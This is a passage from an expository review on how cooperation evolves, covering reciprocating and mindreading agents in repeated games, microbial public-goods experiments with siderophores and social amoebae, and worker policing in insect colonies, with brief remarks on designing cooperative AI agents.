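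Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues returned to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 players, to compare the Reciprocator with fixed strategies. These included constant defection, tit-for-tat, a more generous tit-for-tat that leaves two in three defections unpunished, and an extortion strategy. Without the Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay, lose-shift when both players moved at once, and Forgiver when they took turns. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and otherwise switches, while Forgiver retaliates once and then returns to cooperation. Both won only when errors were rare and games were long, or when the benefit of cooperation was large compared with what the cooperator gave up; otherwise, constant defection won.

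Once the Reciprocator was added, it became the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation also evolved in shorter games and when cooperating brought smaller benefits. The fixed strategies broke down when more than 10 percent of actions went wrong, while the Reciprocator still won at error rates two to three times as high. It also did better than every deterministic strategy that depends only on the previous round.

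The Reciprocator copes with errors because it weighs each action against everything it has seen before. With the same 5 percent error rate, one refusal would lower Bob's belief in a stranger from 50 to 9 percent, but his belief in a long-standing partner only from 99 to 91 percent. He would keep giving to the partner after a second refusal in a row and stop after a third. Win-stay, lose-shift also forgives, since it cooperates again after both players have defected, but it does so with everyone and therefore cooperates half the time against a constant defector.

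### What produces the advantage

Unlike tit-for-tat, the Reciprocator models its partner's mind, draws on a long record, and cares about some partners' payoffs. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separate modelling a partner from caring about its payoff. Their agents also learn a model of their partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they give the partner's payoff a weight of *λ* and their own a weight of 1 − *λ*, however the partner behaves. With *λ* at 0, better models of the partner did not produce cooperation. Two agents with equal and sufficiently high values of *λ* cooperated steadily. When *λ* is above 0.4, cooperating is the better choice in a single round whatever the partner does, given the payoffs used (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector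 and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects).

However, when one agent cared much more than the other, the less caring one exploited it. This suggests that caring about the partner's payoff makes the Reciprocator cooperate, and mindreading helps it withhold that care from partners who don't return it. Learning about the partner raised cooperation a little in Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, but only when *λ* was already close to the level at which cooperation began.

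The long record may account for much of the remaining advantage. Most of the fixed strategies remember only one round. One other rival used a longer history, since it tried to keep its total payoff level with its partner's, but the Reciprocator beat it too in the Game Generator. None of the rivals estimated a partner's type from a long record without also modelling the partner's beliefs. Such a player would use partner inference without mindreading, and it might also cope well with errors. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that it could not tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. That is plausible, but their competition doesn't show how much this would matter.

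The Reciprocator also knows in advance every type it might meet. For fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, it runs a copy of the strategy and checks whether the partner's moves match. An AI agent dealing with unfamiliar programs has no such list, and if the true type is missing, Bayes' rule still assigns all the probability to the types on the list. A new kind of exploiter could then pass for a Reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future versions could discover the types themselves. They also say that nobody can imitate the Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, and that a false cooperator would be detected after a few defections. But a patient exploiter might need only a few, because a Reciprocator accepts a cost of up to *B* times the benefit and so takes its largest losses with the partners it trusts most.

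These simulations deduct nothing from an agent's payoff for thinking. Suppose they did, in the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Without errors, two Reciprocators would each earn 2 per round before the deduction, the same as two tit-for-tat players, who don't have to think. Even a tiny deduction would then put the Reciprocators behind. After a mistake, tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating and average only 1, so Reciprocators could lose up to 1 per round to thinking and still do as well. But two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake, with almost no thinking. Mindreading is therefore most likely to be worthwhile where errors are frequent and defectors are common enough that forgiving indiscriminately lowers an agent's payoff.

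### Cooperation with one's own kind

The Reciprocator gives when *Bb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with a belief, *B*, in place of relatedness. Unlike relatedness, *B* is one player's estimate and can be wrong. But good estimates have a similar effect, because help goes mostly to players of the helper's own type. Mindreading here seems to work partly by identifying relatives from their behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that, unlike greenbeard genes, the Reciprocator needs no separate signal such as a visible mark, because its conduct serves as one. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) also studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma under a Moran process and links cooperation to self-recognition.

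Agents that favour their own type leave out other cooperators. In the last row of the table, Alice gives even though Bob has just refused, which convinces him that she is an altruist. His belief that she is a Reciprocator falls below 1/3, so he stops giving to her. By the same formula, he should stop giving to a tit-for-tat player once he is confident he is facing one. Well-meaning AI agents from different developers could fail to cooperate for the same reason. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues intend the comparison to cover only how a player values others' welfare, not its other preferences, but even small differences in how agents value others could matter.

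Agents may only need to recognise individual partners, not infer their motives, for cooperation to evolve. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations by Alexander Feigel and Alexandre Morozov in which players varied their willingness to cooperate from one opponent to the next, for example in response to appearance. High levels of cooperation evolved without kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity, although players had to recognise the same opponent reliably over several encounters. The players faced only the prisoner's dilemma, where a response that suits an opponent once will probably suit it again. In the Game Generator, by contrast, the options change every time, so a player needs some idea of what its partner values.

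### How deep the reasoning should go

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar attributes human social sophistication to increasingly deep mindreading, such as "she thinks that he thinks that she thinks". *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025), a commentary on this idea, calls the evidence for it weak. Evolutionary models don't give it much support either, because in most of them a little mindreading is useful but deeper mindreading adds nothing or disappears.

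Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, compared five kinds of learner. A level-0 learner estimates how often its partner chooses each option, which is partner inference. A level-1 learner assumes that its partner is at level 0 and works out what that partner must believe. A level-2 learner allows for partners at levels 0 and 1, and so on up to level 4. The learners played hide and seek, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and the "battle of the sexes", a coordination problem in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

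In hide and seek, selection eliminated every level of reasoning except the deepest. In the coordination game, it produced a stable mixture of levels 1 and 2, although the simulation did not penalise deeper reasoning. Players who want to match each other have no reason to be unpredictable, so a shallow reasoner can predict a deeper one quite well.

Level-0 learners died out, which is better evidence for mindreading than a victory over tit-for-tat, because they use the whole record of their partner's choices. But they failed specifically because they couldn't coordinate with each other. Two level-1 learners couldn't either, while mixed pairs did well. Language-model agents have similar trouble in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), where two agents that reason one level deep each expect the other to switch, so neither does. Devaine and colleagues' level-2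 pairs succeeded because one player came to treat its partner as level 0 while the other treated its partner as level 1, which gave them different roles. A convention about who gives way might assign those roles without mindreading.

Devaine and colleagues also added reinforcement learners, which survived only when games were short. In the prisoner's dilemma, their mindreaders defected at every level. The purely self-interested agents in Albarracin and colleagues' simulations mostly defected too.

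Even in pure competition, modelling an opponent more deeply can stop bringing much benefit. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested agents in three versions of rock-paper-scissors and a bidding game. Modelling the opponent's beliefs (the first level) gave a clear advantage, and so did modelling the opponent's beliefs about oneself (the second level). A third level helped only slightly and a fourth hardly at all. When a second-level opponent's predictions fail against a third-level agent, it falls back on simpler play until it regains confidence and changes again. This switching makes it hard to model. In simple rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to benefit more from remembering an opponent's past moves than from modelling its mind. In the bidding game, where players had to plan several rounds ahead, modelling the opponent's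 mind gave a benefit that memory did not.

Players can't cooperate in any of these games, but the same three researchers found a similar pattern in trading, where both sides can gain. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), one level of mindreading led to better trades, a second improved them more, and further levels brought diminishing returns.

In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues studied a game in which cooperation requires trust. Two players take turns choosing whether to claim a resource or pass. The resource starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass, and whoever claims it gets 80 percent. If the first player claims it at once, the two get 0.4 and 0.1. If both pass at all four steps, they get 6.4 and 1.6. As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, reasoning backwards from the end leads a self-interested player to claim the resource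 immediately.

Each simulated player starts with a belief about when others will take the resource and reasons up to four levels from there. For example, if Alice expects to take at step 3, Bob would take at step 2, so she should take at step 1. The reasoning can go wrong at each level. In a population of 500, with selection strength and error rate set to match human experiments, two levels of reasoning were the most common and four the least common, even though the model didn't penalise deeper reasoning. Players that reasoned about others usually expected them to hold out longer than they did themselves. These mistaken beliefs helped cooperation by keeping games going until about halfway. Under two other versions of the reasoning process, levels 0 and 1 fitted the human data best. When the resource didn't grow, players who didn't reason about others dominated.

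*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), a follow-up by Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, explains why deeper reasoning loses out even when it carries no penalty. Each extra level of reasoning passes on the errors of the levels below and adds its own. As selection became stronger, the deepest reasoners disappeared. Level 2 was the most common when there were few errors, and level 1 was the most common when there were more. When errors were very frequent, any reasoning about the other player did more harm than good. At one setting calibrated to human data, the population settled into a stable mixture in which 60 percent of players reasoned one level deep, with a bias toward optimism, and 40 percent aimed for their own highest payoff without considering what the other player would do.

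## Experiments with microbes that share a public good

Bacteria can't estimate a partner's motives, so experiments on them test how much cooperation population structure and chemistry can sustain on their own. Bacteria also reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch cooperation evolve or collapse within weeks. Much of this work uses siderophores, the shared iron-binding molecules introduced earlier. Bacteria need them because most iron in the environment is insoluble, so cells can't absorb it, and because infected animals withhold their iron from bacteria.

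These experiments usually use *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a species that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. Its main siderophore, pyoverdine, is green, and mutants that don't make it form white colonies, so researchers can count the two types by eye. The mutants still have the pyoverdine receptor, so they can use the pyoverdine that other cells secrete.

To find out whether such a mutant is a cheat, researchers grow it and the producer separately and then together. Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) explain in *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia* that a cheat should do badly alone but outcompete producers in a mixture. If the mutant also does well alone, the siderophore wasn't worth making under those conditions. If it loses even in the mixture, the benefit isn't reaching it. Repeating the test with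 plenty of iron, when no cell needs siderophores, shows whether siderophores caused the difference. In *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, O'Brien, Luján and colleagues (2017) found that producers grew faster than non-producers when the strains were apart but slower when they were together, as expected if the non-producers were cheats.

### Who shares a tube and who competes

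In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling used one bacterial strain that makes pyoverdine and one that doesn't to vary relatedness and the scale of competition separately. These two factors tend to change together in nature because limited movement raises relatedness and makes competition more local.

Each of their populations had twelve tubes, with equal numbers of producers and cheats overall at the start. For high relatedness, they started each tube from a single clone, so producers shared siderophores only with other producers. For low relatedness, they used two clones per tube, which often put producers and cheats together. After a day's growth, or about seven generations, they picked colonies to start the next set of tubes. In half of the populations, they first pooled all twelve tubes, which made competition global because a tube that had grown more supplied more of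 the next generation. In the other half, every tube supplied the same number of colonies, so cells competed only with others in their own tube. They ran four populations under each of the four combinations of relatedness and competition for six rounds, or about 42 generations.

Some invented yields show why both choices matter. Suppose a tube of producers yields 10 units of bacteria, a tube of cheats yields 4, and a tube started with one of each yields 8, of which a quarter are producers. If half of all clones are producers and the two-clone tubes receive random pairs, producers make up the following share after one round:

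| | Tubes pooled | Equal numbers from each tube |
|---|---|---|
| **One clone per tube** | 71% | 50% |
| **Two clones per tube** | 47% | 38% |

When each tube holds one clone and all tubes contribute equally, producers gain nothing from being productive. Raising relatedness adds 24 percentage points when the experimenter pools the tubes, but only about half as much when each tube contributes equally.

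The real experiment had the same result. Producers did better with higher relatedness and with global competition, and relatedness made less difference when competition was local. Together, these effects accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the share of producers. Producers became more common under one of the four combinations of relatedness and competition, cheats became more common under two, and the fourth showed no significant change.

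No cell in this experiment could choose its partners or respond to who they were. Which of the two strains won depended on how the experimenters filled and sampled the tubes, so population structure can be enough to sustain one fixed trait that burdens its carriers under selection. The experimenters did the sorting, as in Fletcher and Doebeli's thought experiment. A designer of AI agents can do the same by deciding which agents work together and which ones to keep. Keeping the best agent from every team recreates local competition, so a team of identical cooperators gains nothing by outperforming other teams.

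### Amoebae that stop building

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* makes a larger sacrifice. It normally lives in soil as a single cell and eats bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 amoebae gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into a fruiting body, a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk, which lifts the spores and helps them disperse. A lineage can cheat by forming more than its share of the spores and less than its share of the stalk.

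In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (2011), Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and coworkers tested what happens when relatedness is low. They grew 24 lines from one ancestor for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, starting each round with a million thoroughly mixed spores, so a new mutant was usually surrounded by cells without its mutation. By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the two formed fruiting bodies together. On average, 31 percent of clones could no longer form a fruiting body alone, and in the worst line 69 percent could not. In mixtures with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the share of these mutants rose.

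The non-fruiting mutants probably spread because they cheated, not because they were better at eating bacteria. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, sequenced the evolved lines and found fifteen different mutations in one gene, *grlG*. Some earlier work had linked this gene to hunting bacteria, so better feeding was a possible explanation. But in a parallel experiment they used, where the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage, non-fruiting mutants hardly increased.

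To study high relatedness, the same laboratory grew 90 lines of amoebas, repeatedly restarting each from a single randomly chosen cell. This prevented selection from removing most harmful mutations, so the researchers could estimate how often mutants that can't fruit arise. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, none of the lines lost the ability to fruit in almost a thousand generations. The researchers calculated that a single cell's descendants could divide for at least 100 generations before cheats became a problem. They had also found no cheats that can't fruit among more than 2,000 wild clones.

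The first experiment directly shows that cooperation decays at low relatedness, but the claim that high relatedness is enough to maintain it rests on a calculation from mutation rates. Other experiments support that claim. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity*, controlling how clones of a social amoeba grew and dispersed was enough to stop cheating mutants from spreading. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans et al., 2016) compared eight lines of a normal fungus, whose germinating spores fuse and mix their nuclei, with eight lines of a mutant that can't fuse. Cheats gained their advantage by fusing with non-cheats, so the lines that couldn't fuse were protected.

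*Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* describes a competition between eight strains of these amoebae, which fared differently at high and low relatedness for reasons other than cheating. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater* success even when there are partners to exploit, because a fruiting body with many cheats probably disperses its spores less well.

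### A comparison across gut bacteria

Laboratory populations of one or two strains are much simpler than the communities in which most bacteria live. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, therefore looked for the effect of relatedness across 101 species, using DNA from the stool of 239 healthy people. They calculated each species' relatedness within a host as

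*r* = (*similarity within the host* − *similarity across all hosts*) / (1 − *similarity across all hosts*).

If two bacteria of the same species match at 99.5 percent of their DNA sites when they come from the same person, and at 98 percent when they are drawn from the whole sample, their relatedness, *r*, is (0.995 − 0.98)/(1 − 0.98), or 0.75. More than 90 percent of the species had an average *r* above 0.5, the value for full siblings in animals.

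Simonet and McNally then counted each species' genes for six kinds of cooperation. After they allowed for genome size and shared ancestry, their model predicted 60 percent more genes for secreted products in the species with the highest relatedness (0.93) than in the one with the lowest (0.12). The number of genes for siderophores and for biofilms, the slimy layers in which many bacteria live, also increased with relatedness. Genes for cell-to-cell signalling, secretion machinery and breaking down antibiotics showed no clear relationship with relatedness separately, but the overall effect across the six kinds was positive.

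Differences in how easily species spread between hosts, or in how abundant they are, did not explain the result. There was also no sign that cooperation raises relatedness rather than relatedness raising cooperation. Some unmeasured feature of the species could still be responsible for both cooperation and relatedness. A gene count shows what a species can make, which may differ from how much it makes or how much its neighbours benefit.

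### Protection without recognising cheats

Limited dispersal protects producers because siderophores mostly reach nearby cells, which are often close relatives. In *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018) found that *P. aeruginosa* non-producers in ordinary compost grew more slowly than producers, even when the two shared a dish. In a well-mixed tube, the non-producers would have caught up. The protection depends on density, though. In an earlier compost experiment, non-producers of a related species could grow as fast as producers, possibly because that species reached about a hundred times the density, which left non-producers closer to producers.

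A producer can also keep part of the benefit from a public good it secretes. Leggett, Brown and Reece (2014) note in *War and peace* that secretion leaves the producer better off overall if this share is large enough. Receptors that fit only one strain's siderophore increase the share that stays with the producer and its clones. They also make the siderophore a weapon, because it holds iron in a form that rivals can't use. Simonet and McNally point out that bacteria may then produce more when relatedness is low, the reverse of what we would expect from Hamilton's rule for a shared good.

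Cells also reduce the burden of cooperating by producing the public good only when it is worthwhile. *P. aeruginosa* largely stops making siderophores when iron is plentiful, and when siderophores are already present around it, it tends to reuse them before making new ones. Sathe and colleagues mention evidence that this recycling helps producers compete with cheats. In experiments on siderophores and biofilms, cooperative bacteria became more common as the supply of other resources increased, because cooperating was then less of a burden.

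Some bacteria adjust how much of a public good they produce according to their neighbours. In quorum sensing, each cell releases a signalling molecule and switches on certain behaviours only when the concentration is high enough. O'Brien and colleagues' 2017 paper cites work suggesting that this lets bacteria produce more of the public good when their neighbours are clones. This is more than a fixed response, and the cell may even crudely infer what its partners are like, but it responds to a chemical concentration and needs no model of their beliefs or goals.

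Genetic linkage can make cheating self-defeating. *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, another bacterium that infects people with cystic fibrosis, makes two siderophores, ornibactin and pyochelin. Sathe and colleagues competed a mutant that made neither against strains that made one or both. The mutant outcompeted strains that made pyochelin, but it always lost to the strain that made only ornibactin, whether the culture was shaken or still, whether it was dense or sparse, and whether the mutant was rare or common.

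The reason is the order of the genes. The gene for the ornibactin receptor is downstream of the genes for making ornibactin, and the cell transcribes them together. When Sathe and colleagues deleted a gene needed for production, the cell also made much less messenger RNA for the receptor, so the mutant that no longer made ornibactin could hardly use it either. They checked this by giving the mutant a separate, always active copy of the receptor gene, and it then outcompeted the ornibactin producer.

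A designer could imitate this by making one component of an agent both contribute to a shared resource and draw on it, so that removing the first function also damages the second. Two weaknesses of the bacterial version would carry over. A mutation that lowers production without stopping it may leave a cell with enough receptors to cheat, and over longer periods evolution can break the link. The link also makes cells less flexible. Without it, a cell can make receptors alone and use the siderophores already around it. Sathe and colleagues suggest this may be why many siderophore systems regulate siderophores and receptors separately.

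The success of cheats can also depend on how common they are. Several studies of microbes have found that cheats do relatively better when rare. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues, in *Frequency dependence and cooperation*, show theoretically that this can happen if the population is sufficiently structured or if more cooperation increases total growth. Sathe and colleagues found the opposite with pyochelin. Non-producers did better as they became more common and lost when they made up less than about a tenth of the mixture, so a lone mutant might never spread. Anyone testing a population of agents against free-riders should therefore try several starting proportions, because a trial that starts with equal numbers could miss an invasion or wrongly suggest one.

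### Benefits that leak to other species

In O'Brien and colleagues' compost experiment, relatedness made no difference once other species were present. The researchers filled 72 dishes with sterilised compost and added producers, non-producers or an equal mixture of the two. Half of the dishes also received the compost's natural microbes, and half received toxic levels of copper. Siderophores bind copper outside the cell and keep it from getting in, which makes the surroundings safer for all the microbes there. Cells don't need a matching receptor to benefit from this, as they do to take up the iron.

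In copper-contaminated compost without other species, non-producers grew much better alongside producers than alone. When the natural microbes were present, non-producers grew about equally well with or without producers of their own species. Producers grew at the same rate with or without non-producers, though other species slowed them down. Without copper, the natural microbes did not help non-producers in this way.

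O'Brien and colleagues assumed that siderophores made by the natural microbes protected the non-producers, but didn't measure those siderophores. They also tracked growth for five days, not evolution over many generations. The result therefore shows how the advantage of producing can disappear, but not that producers would die out. Simonet and McNally answer that relatedness still predicts cooperative genes in the gut, where many species exchange nutrients. Both findings could be right, since relatedness can matter on average across species and over long periods even if it doesn't matter for a particular benefit that other species also supply.

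The benefit crossed the group's boundary, so relatedness within *P. aeruginosa* no longer described who provided it or who received it. A designer could foresee this problem by working out who else can use or supply what an agent produces. A trial in clean compost would have missed it because the same molecule does a different job when copper is present. Similarly, a team of AI agents might share search results only with members who contribute, but leave notes in a public folder that help everyone.

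### Cheats outside the laboratory

Cheats are also common in nature. For *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (2017), Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues collected 315 strains of *Pseudomonas* from eight soil and eight pond communities. Of these strains, 8.9 percent made less than 5 percent as much pyoverdine as laboratory strains do, and 14 of the 16 communities contained such strains.

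Making little pyoverdine doesn't prove that a strain cheats, so Butaitė and colleagues tested eight of these strains against producers from their own communities. Each grew better when given a pyoverdine that it could use. In competition with the producers of these pyoverdines, four of the eight won and four lost. All eight did badly against producers whose pyoverdine they couldn't use, and in several cases that pyoverdine slowed their growth even without the producer, probably by binding the remaining iron.

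Using a particular type of siderophore did not exclude strains with the right receptors, and non-producers often carry genes for several receptors. A designer can expect the same problem with any shared format or credential that makes contributions easy to use, because agents that contribute nothing can adopt it too. It would be harder to predict which of those agents will benefit, since half of the strains that could use a pyoverdine still lost to its producer. The survey covers only one moment, so it can't show whether cheats were spreading, but it shows that producers and likely cheats can live in the same community.

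### Producers that change what they produce

Producers can evolve in response to cheats they can't identify. In a 2017 experiment, O'Brien and colleagues kept six populations of *P. aeruginosa* producers with cheats and six without. In the first group, they made cheats 90 percent of the mixture at the start of each round and removed them at the end, so that only the producers could adapt. They pooled the producers from different tubes and restarted each tube from a single producer colony, which gave the more productive tubes more descendants. The experiment ran for 18 rounds, or about 190 generations.

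When cheats were present, the producers that had evolved with them outperformed those that had evolved without them, but the two groups did equally well when grown without cheats. The populations exposed to cheats made fewer siderophores than their ancestor. A new type of colony that became common in these populations made more pyocyanin, a toxin that can also make iron easier to absorb. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the producers had partly replaced one public good with another.

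Someone who measured only siderophores would have concluded that cooperation was declining, although productivity held up. A designer could predict that free-riders will tend to reduce whatever contribution they exploit. Predicting what will replace that contribution would take much more knowledge of what else the agents can do. In this case, the replacement was poisonous to other cells. Anyone who rewards AI agents for a shared result would need to monitor how they achieve it as well as how much each contributes.

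### Several tasks and unfamiliar partners

Most of these experiments follow one trait, but many organisms cooperate in several ways. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, followed four cooperative traits in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. The cells secrete enzymes to digest protein, kill other bacteria for food, and gather into fruiting bodies full of spores when they starve. The spores later stimulate each other to germinate. The researchers took populations through ten cycles in which all four traits mattered, and passed on either 1 percent or 15 percent of the cells at the end of each cycle. Passing on fewer cells reduces diversity, which generally raises relatedness and helps to remove cheats.

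With the 1 percent bottleneck, the bacteria kept their ability to form spores and grew better than their ancestors, but they became worse at killing prey and at germinating. Within four hours, none of the spores from the tested clone had germinated, while all the spores from a clone evolved under the 15 percent bottleneck had. The 15 percent populations lost much of their ability to form spores, yet their clones did better than their ancestors over the whole life cycle, while clones from the 1 percent populations only matched theirs. The detailed measurements cover only a few clones, and germination was tested in just one per treatment, but the results suggest that a structure that protects one kind of cooperation can damage another. Evaluating a team of agents on one shared task could therefore favour a structure that makes them worse at their other work.

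Unfamiliar partners can also make cheating harder. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* describes a strain of *M. xanthus* that cheats on its close relatives but can't form spores when mixed with distantly related strains. It showed some tendency to do worse even with strains that had diverged by 20 mutations or fewer without ever meeting a cheat. Cheating evidently requires some compatibility with the victim, just as cooperation requires some between partners.

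The experiments are much weaker evidence about cooperation with an unfamiliar partner on a new task. The bacteria that reduced their siderophore production had faced the same kind of cheat, in the same medium, for about 190 generations, and selection had removed the lineages that responded badly. An AI agent dividing up an unusual job with a stranger's agent may get only one attempt. It would need either a rule that already covers the case or a way to predict, during the task, what the other agent will do.

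## How insect colonies suppress conflict and coordinate work

Honeybee workers spend their lives rearing offspring that aren't their own. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) defines such insects as eusocial, meaning that they live in groups where some individuals specialise in work or in helping others reproduce. Ants, termites and some other bees and wasps are eusocial too. Eusocial colonies face a social dilemma, because many workers could lay eggs instead of working, and a coordination problem, because thousands of workers must divide the work with nobody in charge. A worker can also act against a particular cheat, for instance by finding and eating its egg, which the bacteria in the previous section can't do.

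### Why workers eat each other's eggs

In bees, ants and wasps, fertilised eggs become females, with genes from both parents, while unfertilised eggs become males, with genes only from their mother. Biologists call this system haplodiploidy. Workers in most species don't mate, but they can still have sons by laying unfertilised eggs.

Which males a worker should favour depends on how likely each male is to carry a copy of a given gene of hers.

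- Her own son carries it half the time, so her relatedness to him is 1/2.
- Her brother can carry it only if she got it from their mother (a chance of 1/2) and he did too (another 1/2). Her relatedness to him is 1/4.
- Her sister's son can carry it only if her sister does. The two sisters share it through their mother with a chance of 1/4. A father has only one set of genes, so all his sperm are identical and his daughters share everything they got from him. If the queen mated with *k* males who each father an equal share, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*k*, which adds 1/(2*k*). The sister passes on half of her genes, so relatedness to her son is 1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

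| Males the queen mated with (*k*) | Own son | Brother | Sister's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker's own son is always her closest relative in this table. But she gains by eating a sister's egg if the colony raises a brother in its place and 1/4 > 1/8 + 1/(4*k*), which is true when *k* is greater than 2. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so honeybee workers should police each other by removing the gain from laying eggs. Ratnieks set out this theory in full in 1988, and a year later he and a colleague found that honeybee workers do kill eggs laid by other workers. The workers don't need to know how often the queen mated. If eating such eggs spreads the genes for doing so, selection will favour workers that respond to the egg's smell.

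### Relatedness or efficiency?

Policing could also evolve because it keeps the colony productive. Workers that lay eggs spend time laying and fighting over dominance, and together they may lay more eggs than the colony can raise. When the queen has mated only once, a worker that eats a sister's egg replaces a nephew (relatedness 0.375) with a brother (0.25). The loss of 0.125 is half her relatedness to a brother, so selection still favours policing if the work it saves lets the colony raise more than half an extra brother for each egg removed. *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera* notes more generally that a policing mutation can take over a population if it makes colonies sufficiently more efficient.

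If relatedness determines who produces the males, workers should produce them in species where queens mate once, and queens should produce them in species where queens mate many times. If efficiency determines it, the number of matings shouldn't matter.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, used genetic data from 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps) to find out whether males were the sons of queens or workers. Workers produced less than a tenth of the males in 72 percent of the species, and more than half in only 10 percent. After allowing for shared ancestry, they found no significant link between relatedness and who produced the males. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of the males.

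Comparisons within a species gave mixed results. Workers of the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* police only in colonies whose queen has mated several times, as the relatedness explanation predicts. Results from four ant species contradicted this explanation. Three of these species do adjust their ratio of males to females according to relatedness, so they seem able to detect relatedness but don't use it to decide whether to police.

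Ratnieks and Wenseleers answer with a larger comparison they published in 2006. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up on average 0.14 percent of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14 percent where the reverse was true. Policing by workers was also more common where relatedness favoured it. Both results held when the comparison allowed for shared ancestry among the species.

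The larger comparison makes it hard to dismiss relatedness, and Hammond and Keller's test could well have missed a moderate effect. But even where relatedness favours workers' sons, the queen produces about 86 percent of the males on average. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports a species in which workers produce most of the males, but this is unusual. In the hornet *Vespa crabro*, queens mate only once, so relatedness favours workers' sons, yet the workers police each other anyway. Relatedness therefore seems to influence how much workers reproduce, while something else, probably including the burden their reproduction places on the colony, keeps the amount low nearly everywhere. Hammond and Keller also allow that the two work together.

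### How much of the altruism is enforced

Policing would matter less if relatedness alone were enough to stop workers laying. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many would lay if nobody interfered. Suppose a colony has *e* workers that lay and *w* that work. One more layer has a chance of about 1/*e* of replacing another male with her own son, but makes the colony less productive by about 1/*w*. In a large colony without policing, most males are workers' sons. Allowing for how much males then contribute to later generations, a worker's own son counts as 1, while a sister and an average male each count as *r*, the relatedness between workers. Laying stops being worthwhile when

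(1 − *r*)/*e* = 2*r*/*w*, so the share of workers that lay is (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

If the queen has mated once, *r* is 0.75 and 14 percent of workers should lay. If she has mated ten times, *r* is 0.3 and 54 percent should lay. A similar calculation gives the share of female larvae that should develop into queens if they could choose.

| | Predicted from relatedness alone | Observed without enforcement | Observed with enforcement |
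|---|---|---|---|
| **Honeybee workers that lay eggs** | 54% | about 40% (colonies without a queen) | 0.01–0.1% |
| **Honeybee larvae that become queens** | 56% | – | 0.01% |
| ***Melipona* larvae that become queens** | 20% | up to 20% | – |

Honeybee workers use food to control which larvae become queens. They raise a few in large cells on royal jelly and feed the rest too little to become queens. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical closed cells, so the workers can't use food this way. Far too many queens hatch, and the workers kill the surplus.

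Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006). Fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing destroyed more of the workers' eggs. In colonies with a queen, workers were more likely to lay in species where they were more closely related. In colonies without a queen, where there is no policing, workers were less likely to lay in species where they were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Evidently, effective policing can more than make up for lower relatedness.

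Ten species is a small sample, and losing the queen not only ends the policing but also removes the pheromones, or chemical signals, that keep workers' ovaries inactive, and leaves the colony with no long-term future to work for. The *Melipona* comparison avoids this problem because the queen is still there, but these bees differ from honeybees in other ways. Still, in both cases without enforcement, the observed share is fairly close to the prediction, which is good evidence that family ties alone would leave many females trying to reproduce.

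AI agents that share only some goals but check each other's work might likewise cooperate better than more closely aligned agents without checks. The agents would need a reason to check each other, as honeybee workers do.

### Policing that appears as a colony grows

The carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* gives a cleaner test of relatedness. Each colony has one queen, who mates once, so relatedness stays the same while policing changes as the colony grows. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, placed eggs with groups of workers from 15 colonies at different stages of growth and counted the survivors a day later. When the colonies had 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90 percent of worker-laid eggs survived, but none survived once the colonies had more than 1,000. Nearly all of the eggs laid by the workers' own queen survived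 at both stages.

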